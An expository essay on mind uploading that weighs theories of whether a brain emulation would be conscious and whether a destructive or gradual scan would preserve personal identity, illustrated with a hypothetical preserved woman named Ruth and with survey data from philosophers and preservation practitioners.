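According to integrated information theory (IIT), an emulation on an ordinary computer would lack the integration needed for consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised the theory, and he and Christof Koch explain it in *Consciousness* (2014). In this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, in ways that its parts taken separately do not. Φ (phi) measures this as the amount the system's pattern of causes and effects would change if the system were cut at its weakest link. If the cut would make no difference, Φ is zero and the system has no experience as a whole.

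The theory fits several facts about brains. The cerebellum has many neurons but contributes little to consciousness, and its modules work largely independently. A magnetic pulse to the cortex of an awake person sets off a widespread, varied response. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

Tononi and Koch apply the theory to the physical computer and ignore what its program represents. Each transistor interacts with only a few others, so they expect the machine to break up into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ, even if the program modelled every synapse of a human brain. They compare this to simulating a star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a very simple computer that exactly reproduces the behaviour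 of another small system. By IIT's measure, the two don't have equivalent experiences, whatever the simulated system does.

IIT would not rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. IIT's supporters could therefore accept that a brain made of suitably connected chips is conscious, but disagree with Chalmers once the workers begin to double up. They would then have to say that experience disappears during the doubling up while the subject goes on talking about red uniforms. They accept this because, on their theory, behaviour is no test of consciousness.

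Kanai and Ma question two of the theory's assumptions. The first is that the relevant parts of a computer are its transistors. The parts could instead be combinations of hardware elements that better capture how the running system is organised. The second is that a system can be conscious only at the level of detail where Φ is highest. Without this rule, an emulation might have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever happened among the transistors.

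Tononi and Koch also accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory has a minimal experience, which many people would take as a reason to reject IIT. The evidence for the theory comes entirely from brains, so applying it to computers is an extrapolation. An upload's claim to be conscious would not refute IIT, because the theory predicts that an unconscious upload would make the same claim. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on which theory better explains human consciousness.

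### Does consciousness need a living body?

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks people expect conscious machines partly because intelligence, language and consciousness go together in humans. He also doubts that everything important in a brain is computation in the standard sense. An algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, whereas a brain depends on fine timing, continuous electric fields and drifting chemicals. A computer can usually only approximate these. Other functions require particular physical processes, which is why a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

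Kanai and Ma answer that if timing, chemistry or the body matters, an emulation should include it. Engineers could reproduce the timing by running the model at the speed of a living brain. The answer is weaker for metabolism if Seth is right that consciousness depends on an organism keeping itself alive, because simulating that process doesn't carry it out. But Seth would then need to explain why self-maintenance produces experience, and the fact that every conscious being we know of is alive doesn't explain it. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, and he considers conscious AI more plausible the more brain-like or life-like it becomes.

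Pober and Schwitzgebel argue from astronomy that consciousness doesn't need our kind of flesh. They build on Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), an earlier article which extends the Copernican principle, that Earth has no special position in the universe, to minds. The newer paper has three premises:

1. The universe has contained, or will contain, at least a thousand species that pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways.
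2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. At least some of those made of different materials are conscious.

The first requires only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, and the median scientific estimate is above one per galaxy. For the second, they cite chemistry that might support life in clouds of sulphuric acid. The third relies on the Copernican principle. If all these species behaved in equally sophisticated ways but only those with our chemistry felt anything, we would be inexplicably lucky. *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (Sanford, 2026) reports that Schwitzgebel considers it almost certain that consciousness doesn't depend on flesh and blood.

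The argument makes it less plausible that experience requires Earth's biochemistry, but it does little to show that uploads would be conscious. The imagined aliens are alive, so Seth could accept the conclusion. Pober and Schwitzgebel also grant that *humanlike* consciousness, which Ruth's upload is meant to provide, might need something very close to a human brain. Pober would assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them.

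### Belrose on copying and resetting

In *AIs are not people* (August 2026), former AI researcher Belrose argues that software can never be conscious because anyone can copy it, reset it and run it again exactly as before. Living things, by contrast, learn and forget irreversibly, and nobody can pause them or restore them from a backup. Belrose writes about AI, but an upload would also be software that its operators could copy and restart.

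One reply, suggested by Kanai and Ma's framework, is that two running copies would be two conscious processes, just as two similar brains belong to two people. Pausing and branching raise hard questions about who survives, but they don't show that a running copy feels nothing. It is also unclear why the mere possibility of copying should matter. If someone invented a machine that could perfectly duplicate a living brain and restore it to an earlier state, we would not conclude that people had stopped feeling pain.

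Belrose also argues that origins matter, because a banknote and a perfect forgery differ only in their history. Organisms develop by themselves, whereas engineers impose a design on a computer from outside. This applies less clearly to an upload than to a chatbot, since the organisation of Ruth's upload would have developed in Ruth. A copied banknote is a forgery because its legal status depends on who printed it, and Belrose would have to show that experience depends on history in a similar way. The essay also warns that AIs with legal rights would soon outnumber people, which is a reason for caution about granting rights but has no bearing on whether AIs have feelings.

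### Which views leave room for a conscious upload?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness into three groups: those that count against computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible, those that would make it unlikely in practice, and those that would make it impossible. For uploading, it helps to distinguish ordinary computers from hardware whose physical parts interact as neurons do.

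| View | Upload on an ordinary computer | Upload on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if it has the brain's organisation | Conscious, on the same condition |
| Searle's view | Not conscious merely by running the program | Possibly, if the hardware has the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Conscious, if its physical causal structure is close enough to a brain's |
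| Seth's biological naturalism | Very unlikely | More plausible, especially if the system is life-like |
| Experience is a pattern of living brain tissue | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Belrose's view | Not conscious | Probably not conscious |

Only the last two rows appear to rule out conscious uploads altogether. Belrose allows that self-organising systems can be conscious, but an upload requires hardware that engineers can set to a scanned state, and they could set a second machine to the same state. On the fifth view, which Mogensen uses to illustrate his answer to Chalmers, an upload could be conscious only if someone grew a brain for it.

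Brain-like hardware would be the safer choice for anyone unsure which view is right, since no view in the table favours the ordinary computer. It would also be harder to obtain, because nobody has built it on the scale of a human brain.

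## Is the uploaded copy the same person?

An upload could be conscious and remember Ruth's life as its own without being Ruth. Chalmers makes this point with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation as his, so by his own principle the two have the same experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The argument that uploads would be conscious therefore doesn't show that anyone would survive uploading. Whether they would depends on what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one.

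To keep this question separate, assume from here on that the upload is conscious and that the scan missed nothing important.

### Three ways to upload a person

Chalmers describes three forms of uploading, which differ in what happens to the original brain.

Slicing and scanning Ruth's preserved brain would destroy it. This is called destructive uploading, and many people expect this form to come first.

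In gradual uploading, a microscopic machine attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its work, then moves on to the next. The replacement could be a chip inside the head or a program that exchanges radio signals with the rest of the brain. Once every neuron has been replaced, the whole mind runs on artificial parts.

Nondestructive uploading copies a living brain and leaves it working. It would probably need a scanner that could record individual synapses from outside the skull, and no such scanner is foreseeable. Microscopic machines could also do it in principle, if they recorded what each neuron did but left it in place.

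### The argument from a surviving original

Suppose a clinic scans Ruth without harming her. The next day, a woman wakes up in Ruth's bed and an upload wakes up in a computer. It is natural to think that the woman is Ruth and that she keeps Ruth's house, money and friends. The upload may have rights of its own, but not those. Chalmers builds his pessimistic argument on this reaction. With Ruth in place of his own example, it has two premises and a conclusion:

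1. In nondestructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth in nondestructive uploading, it is not Ruth in destructive uploading either.
3. In destructive uploading, the upload is therefore not Ruth.

The second premise is plausible because the computer runs the same program in both cases. Destroying the brain adds nothing to the upload, so it is hard to see how its destruction could turn the upload into Ruth.

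The first premise has some support from logic. Let R be Ruth before the scan, B the woman in the bed and U the upload.

1. Suppose that U = R and B = R.
2. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other, so U = B.
3. If U = B, everything true of one is true of the other.
4. B has a toothache and U does not, so U ≠ B.
5. At least one of the suppositions in step 1 is therefore false.

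The contradiction doesn't depend on computers. It would also arise if the clinic destroyed the brain and started two uploads from one scan. It also doesn't show which supposition is false. Someone could insist that the upload is Ruth and the woman in the bed is not, though few people would. The philosopher David Lewis suggested avoiding the choice by saying that two people had shared one body all along. That is consistent, but it makes the number of people in Ruth's bed on Sunday depend on what a clinic does on Monday.

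### Psychological continuity and the closest continuer

Psychological theories of identity hold that Ruth survives as whoever is mentally continuous with her, meaning that the later person's memories, intentions and character come from hers through a suitable chain of causes. An upload could meet this condition, since it would remember Ruth's wedding only because her brain had stored the memory. But two people can meet it at once, so defenders need a way to deal with duplicates.

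The simplest is a no-branching rule, under which a later person is Ruth only if nobody else is also psychologically continuous with her. After a nondestructive scan, the woman in the bed and the upload both qualify, so neither is Ruth. This is hard to accept because it means a painless scan can end a sleeping woman's existence without changing anything about her.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, published in 1981, avoids that result. A later person is Ruth if that person continues her more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. The woman in the bed has Ruth's brain and body as well as her memories, so she is a closer continuer than the upload and is Ruth. If the clinic had destroyed the brain, the upload would have been the closest continuer. Someone who accepts this theory can reject the second premise of the pessimistic argument. Two identical uploads with no surviving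 original would tie, so neither would be Ruth.

Under both rules, Ruth's survival can depend on events that don't affect her. Suppose the scan leaves her brain intact but damages her heart, and she dies an hour after the upload starts running. For that hour she is the closest continuer, so the upload is someone else, and it is hard to see how it could become Ruth when she dies. If the scanner had destroyed her brain immediately, she would have survived as the upload, possibly for years.

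Late copies are also a problem for the no-branching rule. If an operator in another country starts a second upload from the same file a year later, two people are continuous with the Ruth who lay down for the scan. Under the rule, the first upload either stops being Ruth or never was Ruth, though nothing about it has changed.

Bernard Williams raised the underlying objection in the 1950s. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert, and they couldn't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that neither would be, and that Charles would not be Fawkes even if nothing had happened to Robert. Anyone who agrees that Charles's identity can't depend on Robert has a good reason to accept the second premise of the pessimistic argument.

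### Parfit's view that identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit accepted the logic of the duplication problem but denied that it should trouble anyone facing a scan. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a traveller enters a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, then destroys the body. A radio signal carries the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. On a later trip, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart. He learns that he has a few days to live, and he can talk to his replica on Mars.

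In the first story, the trip seems like a fast way to travel. In the second, the traveller appears to be dying while a stranger takes over his life. But the machines produce the same kind of replica both times.

Parfit's main argument uses surgery instead of copying. It relies on the fact that people can live with only one hemisphere of the upper brain.

1. If surgeons moved one of a patient's hemispheres into a new body and discarded the other, the patient could survive.
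2. Suppose they move both hemispheres, each into a different body. The patient has the same relation to each of the two resulting people as in the single transplant.
3. The two people are not identical to each other, so the patient can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to choose one.
4. The patient has nevertheless lost nothing that the single transplant would have preserved. A double success can't amount to a failure.
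5. What made the single transplant worth having was therefore something other than identity.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, which he called relation R. Ruth would have this relation to her upload whether or not the original lived. She could therefore agree that the upload is not strictly identical to her and still regard a destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument.

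Parfit's argument about surgery may not extend to uploading, however, because each person in his double transplant receives half of the original living brain, while an upload receives none of it. Parfit held that any reliable cause of psychological continuity would do, but someone who thinks that the brain itself matters could accept his argument about surgery and still refuse to be scanned. His conclusion is also hard to believe. To accept it, Ruth, dying of heart damage next to a healthy upload, would have to regard her death as little worse than a loss of duplicate memories. Parfit admitted that his own intuitions never fully matched his theory.

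### Branches, and a pattern with many instances

Supporters of uploading disagree about how to treat copies. McKenzie and colleagues describe a view called branching identity, which Michael Cerullo has defended. On this view, a life can divide, and every branch continues the life of the person before the split. The branches immediately become distinct people, so ending any of them would be a death. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth instead argues that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible if the memories survive elsewhere. A safety project that tested copies and discarded the failures would be killing people on Cerullo's view, but not necessarily on Hayworth's.

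Branching identity avoids the duplication contradiction only if continuing Ruth's life is different from being identical to her, which brings it close to Parfit's position. It also does not settle the practical disputes, since two people would have equally good claims to one house and one marriage.

Ruth might instead be a pattern, as a novel is a sequence of words. Five copies of *Middlemarch* are five instances of one novel, and the woman in the bed and the upload would likewise be two instances of one Ruth. Neither would be strictly identical to R, so the contradiction would disappear.

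Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that mind uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind. He adds that the leading theories of identity rule this out because they treat a mind as a particular concrete thing. The pattern view also has implications that are hard to accept. Ruth feels pain and learns new things, whereas a novel can't feel pain and doesn't change when someone scribbles in one copy. And if every instance stopped running but the file remained on a disk, Ruth would presumably still exist, as a novel does when nobody is reading it, but that isn't the kind of survival people usually hope for.

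### Bodies, brains and animals

Williams later gave a reason to think that people go where their bodies go. In his thought experiment, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that he will first erase your memories and give you another person's. You would still be afraid, and it wouldn't help much to hear that he will put your memories into someone else's head. But Williams also showed that when similar events are described as two people exchanging bodies, most of us expect to go with our memories. Our reactions depend heavily on how the story is told, which makes them poor evidence for any theory.

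Eric Olson's position, animalism, relies less on such reactions. A human animal is sitting in Ruth's chair. It has a working brain, so it thinks. If Ruth were something other than that animal, the chair would hold two thinkers with the same thoughts. Olson concludes that she is the animal. An animal doesn't move into a computer when a machine records its brain, so a destructive scan would kill her.

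Animalism solves the duplication problem without an extra rule, since only one of the candidates is a human animal. But if surgeons moved the upper part of Ruth's brain into another body, and that body woke up with her memories and character, Olson would say that Ruth was the body left behind. People who can't accept this often say that Ruth goes wherever enough of her living brain goes. That view also rules out surviving a destructive scan, because none of the living brain reaches the computer.

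Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to uploading on different grounds. Ordinary objects move along unbroken paths, but to survive a destructive scan as an upload, Ruth would have to jump from her skull to a data centre at the moment of the scan, perhaps to another continent. The clinic could also send the data to ten centres at once, and no ordinary object can be wholly in ten places at the same time. The upload therefore looks more like a copy of Ruth than like Ruth herself.

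An optimist could answer that some things survive such a jump. Two chess players can stop a game, write down the position and finish the same game on another board in another city. Corabi and Schneider's objection, which is convincing if a person resembles the board, is much less so if a person resembles the game. The example also shows the limits of the optimist's answer, because other players could set up the position on ten boards and finish it in ten ways.

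### The argument from gradual replacement

Chalmers sets an optimistic argument against the pessimistic one. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Ruth's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work. Call her Ruth₀ at the start and Ruth₁₀₀ after 100 months, when nothing biological remains in her brain.

1. For every month n from 0 to 99, Ruthₙ₊₁ is identical to Ruthₙ.
2. If that is true of every month, Ruth₁₀₀ is identical to Ruth₀.
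3. Ruth₁₀₀ is therefore identical to Ruth₀.

The second premise follows from the same rule about identity that created the problem with duplicates. A critic who rejects the first premise has to name a month in which the operation killed her. Surgeons could then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron was fatal. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of brain cells might also be killing people without anyone noticing.

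Many small steps can add up to a large change, just as taking away one grain of sand at a time eventually removes the heap. A critic could say that Ruth survives less and less, or that at some stage there is no definite answer to whether she has survived. Chalmers finds it unclear why we should accept this, since the same reasoning might show that the natural replacement of matter in our brains is gradually killing us.

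He also argues from the continuity of consciousness. If Ruth stays awake throughout, replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt her consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next. It therefore forms a single continuous stream over the whole process, and if there is a single stream, she survives. The last step is the most doubtful. In Parfit's double transplant, one stream might divide into two without interruption, and the two couldn't both belong to the original patient. Continuity of consciousness is therefore good evidence of survival only if the stream has not split.

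So far the argument covers only gradual uploading. Chalmers extends it to a sudden scan:

1. Ruth survives gradual uploading.
2. If she survives gradual uploading, she survives instant destructive uploading.
3. She therefore survives instant destructive uploading.

The second premise depends on imagining the procedure sped up from months to hours, then minutes, then seconds. No stage seems different in principle from the one before, and an instant scan is the limit of this series. But the conclusion contradicts that of the pessimistic argument, so at least one of the two arguments has a false premise.

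### Changing the speed and the size of the steps

The table shows what replacing the brain's 86 billion neurons one at a time would involve at different speeds.

| Time for the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | About 270 | 0.00000003% |
| One day | About 1 million | 0.0001% |
| One minute | About 1.4 billion | 0.2% |
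| One second | 86 billion | 10% |

These figures show no point at which Ruth would stop surviving. Chalmers accepts that the case for continuous consciousness is weaker near the bottom, where large parts of the brain change from one moment to the next.

A more useful boundary may be the time a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and takes a little longer to affect the next neuron. If the replacement took a day, old and new neurons would exchange signals throughout, and even in one second they could exchange a few. But if all 86 billion replacements took less than a thousandth of a second, the last old neuron would be gone before a signal from it could reach a new one. Although the procedure would still replace the neurons one at a time, it would hardly differ from an instant scan.

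Replacing neurons one by one therefore can't be important in itself. If gradual replacement has an advantage, it more likely comes from old and new parts working together for a while. Chalmers thinks a similar point is the pessimist's best reply to his optimistic argument: the intermediate stages carry identity from the old system to the new one, and an instant scan has none.

Changing the size of the steps tests this idea. Suppose surgeons replace one of Ruth's hemispheres with an artificial one, let the two halves work together for a year, and then replace the other. Ruth should survive the first operation, because patients survive losing a hemisphere even without a substitute. In the second operation, the hemisphere left in place is the artificial one, so whether she survives depends on whether it became part of her during the year. Someone who thinks it did should accept uploading in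 two steps, while someone who identifies Ruth with her living brain will say that the second operation kills her.

A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre calls gradual replacement "copy and delete". This fairly describes each step, in which the machine copies what a neuron does and then removes the neuron. So gradual uploading is a long series of tiny destructive uploads. It differs from a sudden scan only in that the rest of the brain keeps running during each one.

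Gradual uploading could also produce two candidates for the same person. Surgeons could keep the removed neurons alive and reassemble them into a second brain. The upload would have developed from the original brain without interruption, but the second brain would have all the original matter. The ship of Theseus raises the same puzzle when its owners gradually replace every plank and someone else rebuilds the ship from the old ones. Chalmers notes that the question about the ship may be partly about how to use words, whereas personal survival seems to involve something deeper. Operators could also copy the program after a gradual upload, which would raise the original problem again.

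Gradual replacement and a sudden scan therefore differ only in degree, and the difference matters only on some theories. Psychological theories don't require old and new parts to work together. Animalists wouldn't consider such cooperation between parts enough if the living body were thrown away at the end. The difference matters most to people who regard a person as a continuing process.

### Kurzweil on his own copy

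In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) considers whether he would survive as a copy and reaches a dilemma. The molecules in his body change within weeks, so he concludes that he isn't the matter it is made of. What persists is a pattern, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. An accurate copy would share that pattern, but he doesn't believe the copy would be him. Someone could make it while he slept, and he might never know. He might object if he then heard that his old body was no longer needed.

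He concludes that copying him and destroying the original would end him. He then calls this "entirely equivalent" to gradual replacement, since both leave a new version and no old one. It follows that gradual replacement would end him too. But his body constantly replaces its molecules, so he asks whether someone else is constantly taking his place.

In his 2005 book he repeated the dilemma, but added a step-by-step description of the gradual operation. After each step he noted that he was still there, so his identity appeared to survive. He then argued, as before, that gradual replacement would end his existence. He left the puzzle unsolved but still described himself as a pattern that persists over time.

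His claims don't all fit together:

1. He is a pattern.
2. A perfect copy would have the same pattern.
3. The copy would not be him.
4. Copying him and destroying the original is equivalent to replacing him gradually.
5. He survives the natural replacement of his molecules.

If having the pattern is enough to be Kurzweil, the first two claims contradict the third. The last three claims also conflict if natural replacement is a form of gradual replacement. Kurzweil presents the second conflict as a dilemma, but he doesn't resolve the first.

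Kurzweil could repair his position by saying that he is one continuing occurrence of the pattern, in which each stage grows out of the one before. Natural turnover and gradual replacement would continue that occurrence, while a copy would begin a new one. He would have to give up the fourth claim, because two processes can produce the same result in different ways. On this view, a person could not survive by being scanned, so the nanobots in his forecast of uploading would produce only copies. His more recent emphasis on connecting living brains to computers fits this view better.

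He also overstates the biological turnover he relies on. Most of a neuron's molecules are replaced, but its DNA generally lasts for life and some of its proteins last for years. Natural turnover still shows that a person can survive losing a great deal of matter, but not that a person could survive a change from cells to silicon or the replacement of everything at once. *This is your brain on neural implants* is more reassuring, noting that people whose molecules change every few months assume they are not continually destroyed and recreated.

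### Why asking the upload would not help

Ruth's upload would remember lying down for the scan and then waking up. It would probably report that the procedure had worked and that it was Ruth. This tells us nothing about whether it is her, because a faithful copy would say the same in either case. In terms of probability,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if it is Ruth) ÷ P(report if it is not Ruth)

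An accurate upload of someone who expected to survive would almost certainly say that it is the same person, whether or not it is. Its saying so therefore barely changes the odds that the person survived.

If a clinic uploaded a woman named Ruth without destroying her brain, then put her and the upload in identical rooms, one real and one virtual, both would have the same memories and the same conviction of being Ruth. Neither could tell by introspection which of them was the original.

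One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues remarked that a faithful emulation of someone keen on emulation would remain keen on it, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to discover what it was. An upload's opinion about its identity is thus mainly evidence of what the person believed before the scan. It may also help to show that the copy is accurate, but accuracy is already assumed here.

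Chalmers expects gradual uploads to convince most people that they are conscious and have survived. That prediction about public opinion is plausible, but the uploads would behave the same way even if they had not survived.

### What philosophers and preservation practitioners think

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the item on uploading as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The organisers gave this question to a random sixth of the participants and let the others answer it if they wished. Everyone received a similar question about a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter.

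Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked preservation practitioners a longer question about emulation "as a revival option for yourself" and told them to imagine that it was done optimally. Of the 46 practitioners invited, 22 took part.

| Question | Survival or revival | Death or no revival | Other or unsure | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 25% | About 1,580 |
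| Philosophers, uploading | 27% | 54% | 18% | About 1,020 |
| Practitioners, optimal emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% | 22 |

The philosophers' figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. Letting volunteers answer the uploading question seems to have made little difference. Counting those who skipped the question, 25 percent of the participants assigned it chose survival and 52 percent chose death, compared with 25 and 49 percent of everyone who saw it.

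The question's wording is a bigger problem. It doesn't tell respondents to assume that the upload is conscious, so some may have answered "death" because they think uploads would feel nothing. In the same survey, only 39 percent thought that any future AI systems would be conscious. Such doubts could explain part of the gap between the answers on uploading and those on the teletransporter, which produces a living human being. The word "replaced" also covers both a sudden scan and a gradual operation, which many philosophers would judge differently.

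Philosophers' answers about survival depend heavily on their theory of identity. The 2009 survey asked about the teletransporter but not about uploading. In Chalmers's breakdown of the results, 67 percent of philosophers who favoured a psychological view chose survival and 22 percent chose death. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent death. Among those who held that identity is a further fact beyond any bodily or psychological continuity, 33 percent chose survival and 47 percent death. In 2020, 44 percent of respondents favoured a psychological view, 19 percent a biological one and 15 percent the further-fact view.

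The practitioners' optimism is weak evidence about survival. McKenzie and colleagues recruited them through a preservation conference and personal networks, and people who doubt that emulation could revive anyone have less reason to join the field. Respondents with no interest in preservation for themselves were asked to answer the way someone they knew might. The answers also combined revival with "continuity of experience", which a follower of Parfit might want to separate. The survey does show that even people who work on preservation disagree about the issue. McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey, of people who favour cryonics, in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

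### What to do if someone offers a destructive scan

The theories give different answers to a healthy person who has to choose.

| View | Would Ruth survive a destructive scan? | What follows for her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with a no-branching rule | Yes, if only one upload runs | Accept only if the clinic guarantees that nobody will start a second copy |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if no closer or equally close rival exists | Accept only if the original brain stops before the upload starts, and allow no equal copies |
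| Parfit's view | Not necessarily, but what matters would continue | Treat it as about as good as ordinary survival, however many copies run |
| Branching identity | Yes, as every branch | Accept, but remember that each copy is someone who can die |
| A person is a pattern | Yes, as an instance of the pattern | Accept, and keep backups |
| Animalism or a living-brain view | No | Refuse |
| Corabi and Schneider's objection | No | Refuse |

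Someone unsure which view is right also has to consider what she would be giving up. If Ruth thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an accurate upload would be her and a 50 percent chance that the scan will work, her chance of surviving is 20 percent. That is a bad risk for a healthy woman with decades ahead of her, but it might be a good one if she had only a day to live. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would still hesitate before a destructive scan. He would happily choose gradual uploading, which he considers the safest form.

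The choice is harder when another treatment is available. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis at Caltech, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient dying after a car crash. Doctors can either scan her brain and let a computer control a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain. On a psychological theory, either procedure could save her, so she should choose the one more likely to preserve her memories and character. On a living-brain view, she should choose the transplant even if it is much more likely to fail, because the scan could not save her.

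A person who would refuse the scan as a way to survive might still want an upload to exist, because it could finish her work or keep her daughter company. Chalmers similarly allows that a surviving twin might be some consolation. These reasons for leaving a copy behind would be equally good if she expected to die.

Ruth's case differs from all of these because she is already dead and her brain is in storage. A destructive scan would take no years of life from her, but it would destroy tissue that some future technology might revive. Chalmers compares such a revival to waking from a long coma, and people who doubt that an upload could be Ruth may still accept that the revived patient would be her. If she had shared that doubt, she could have left instructions to keep her brain intact until it could be scanned without being destroyed, or until it was clear that nobody could ever revive it.
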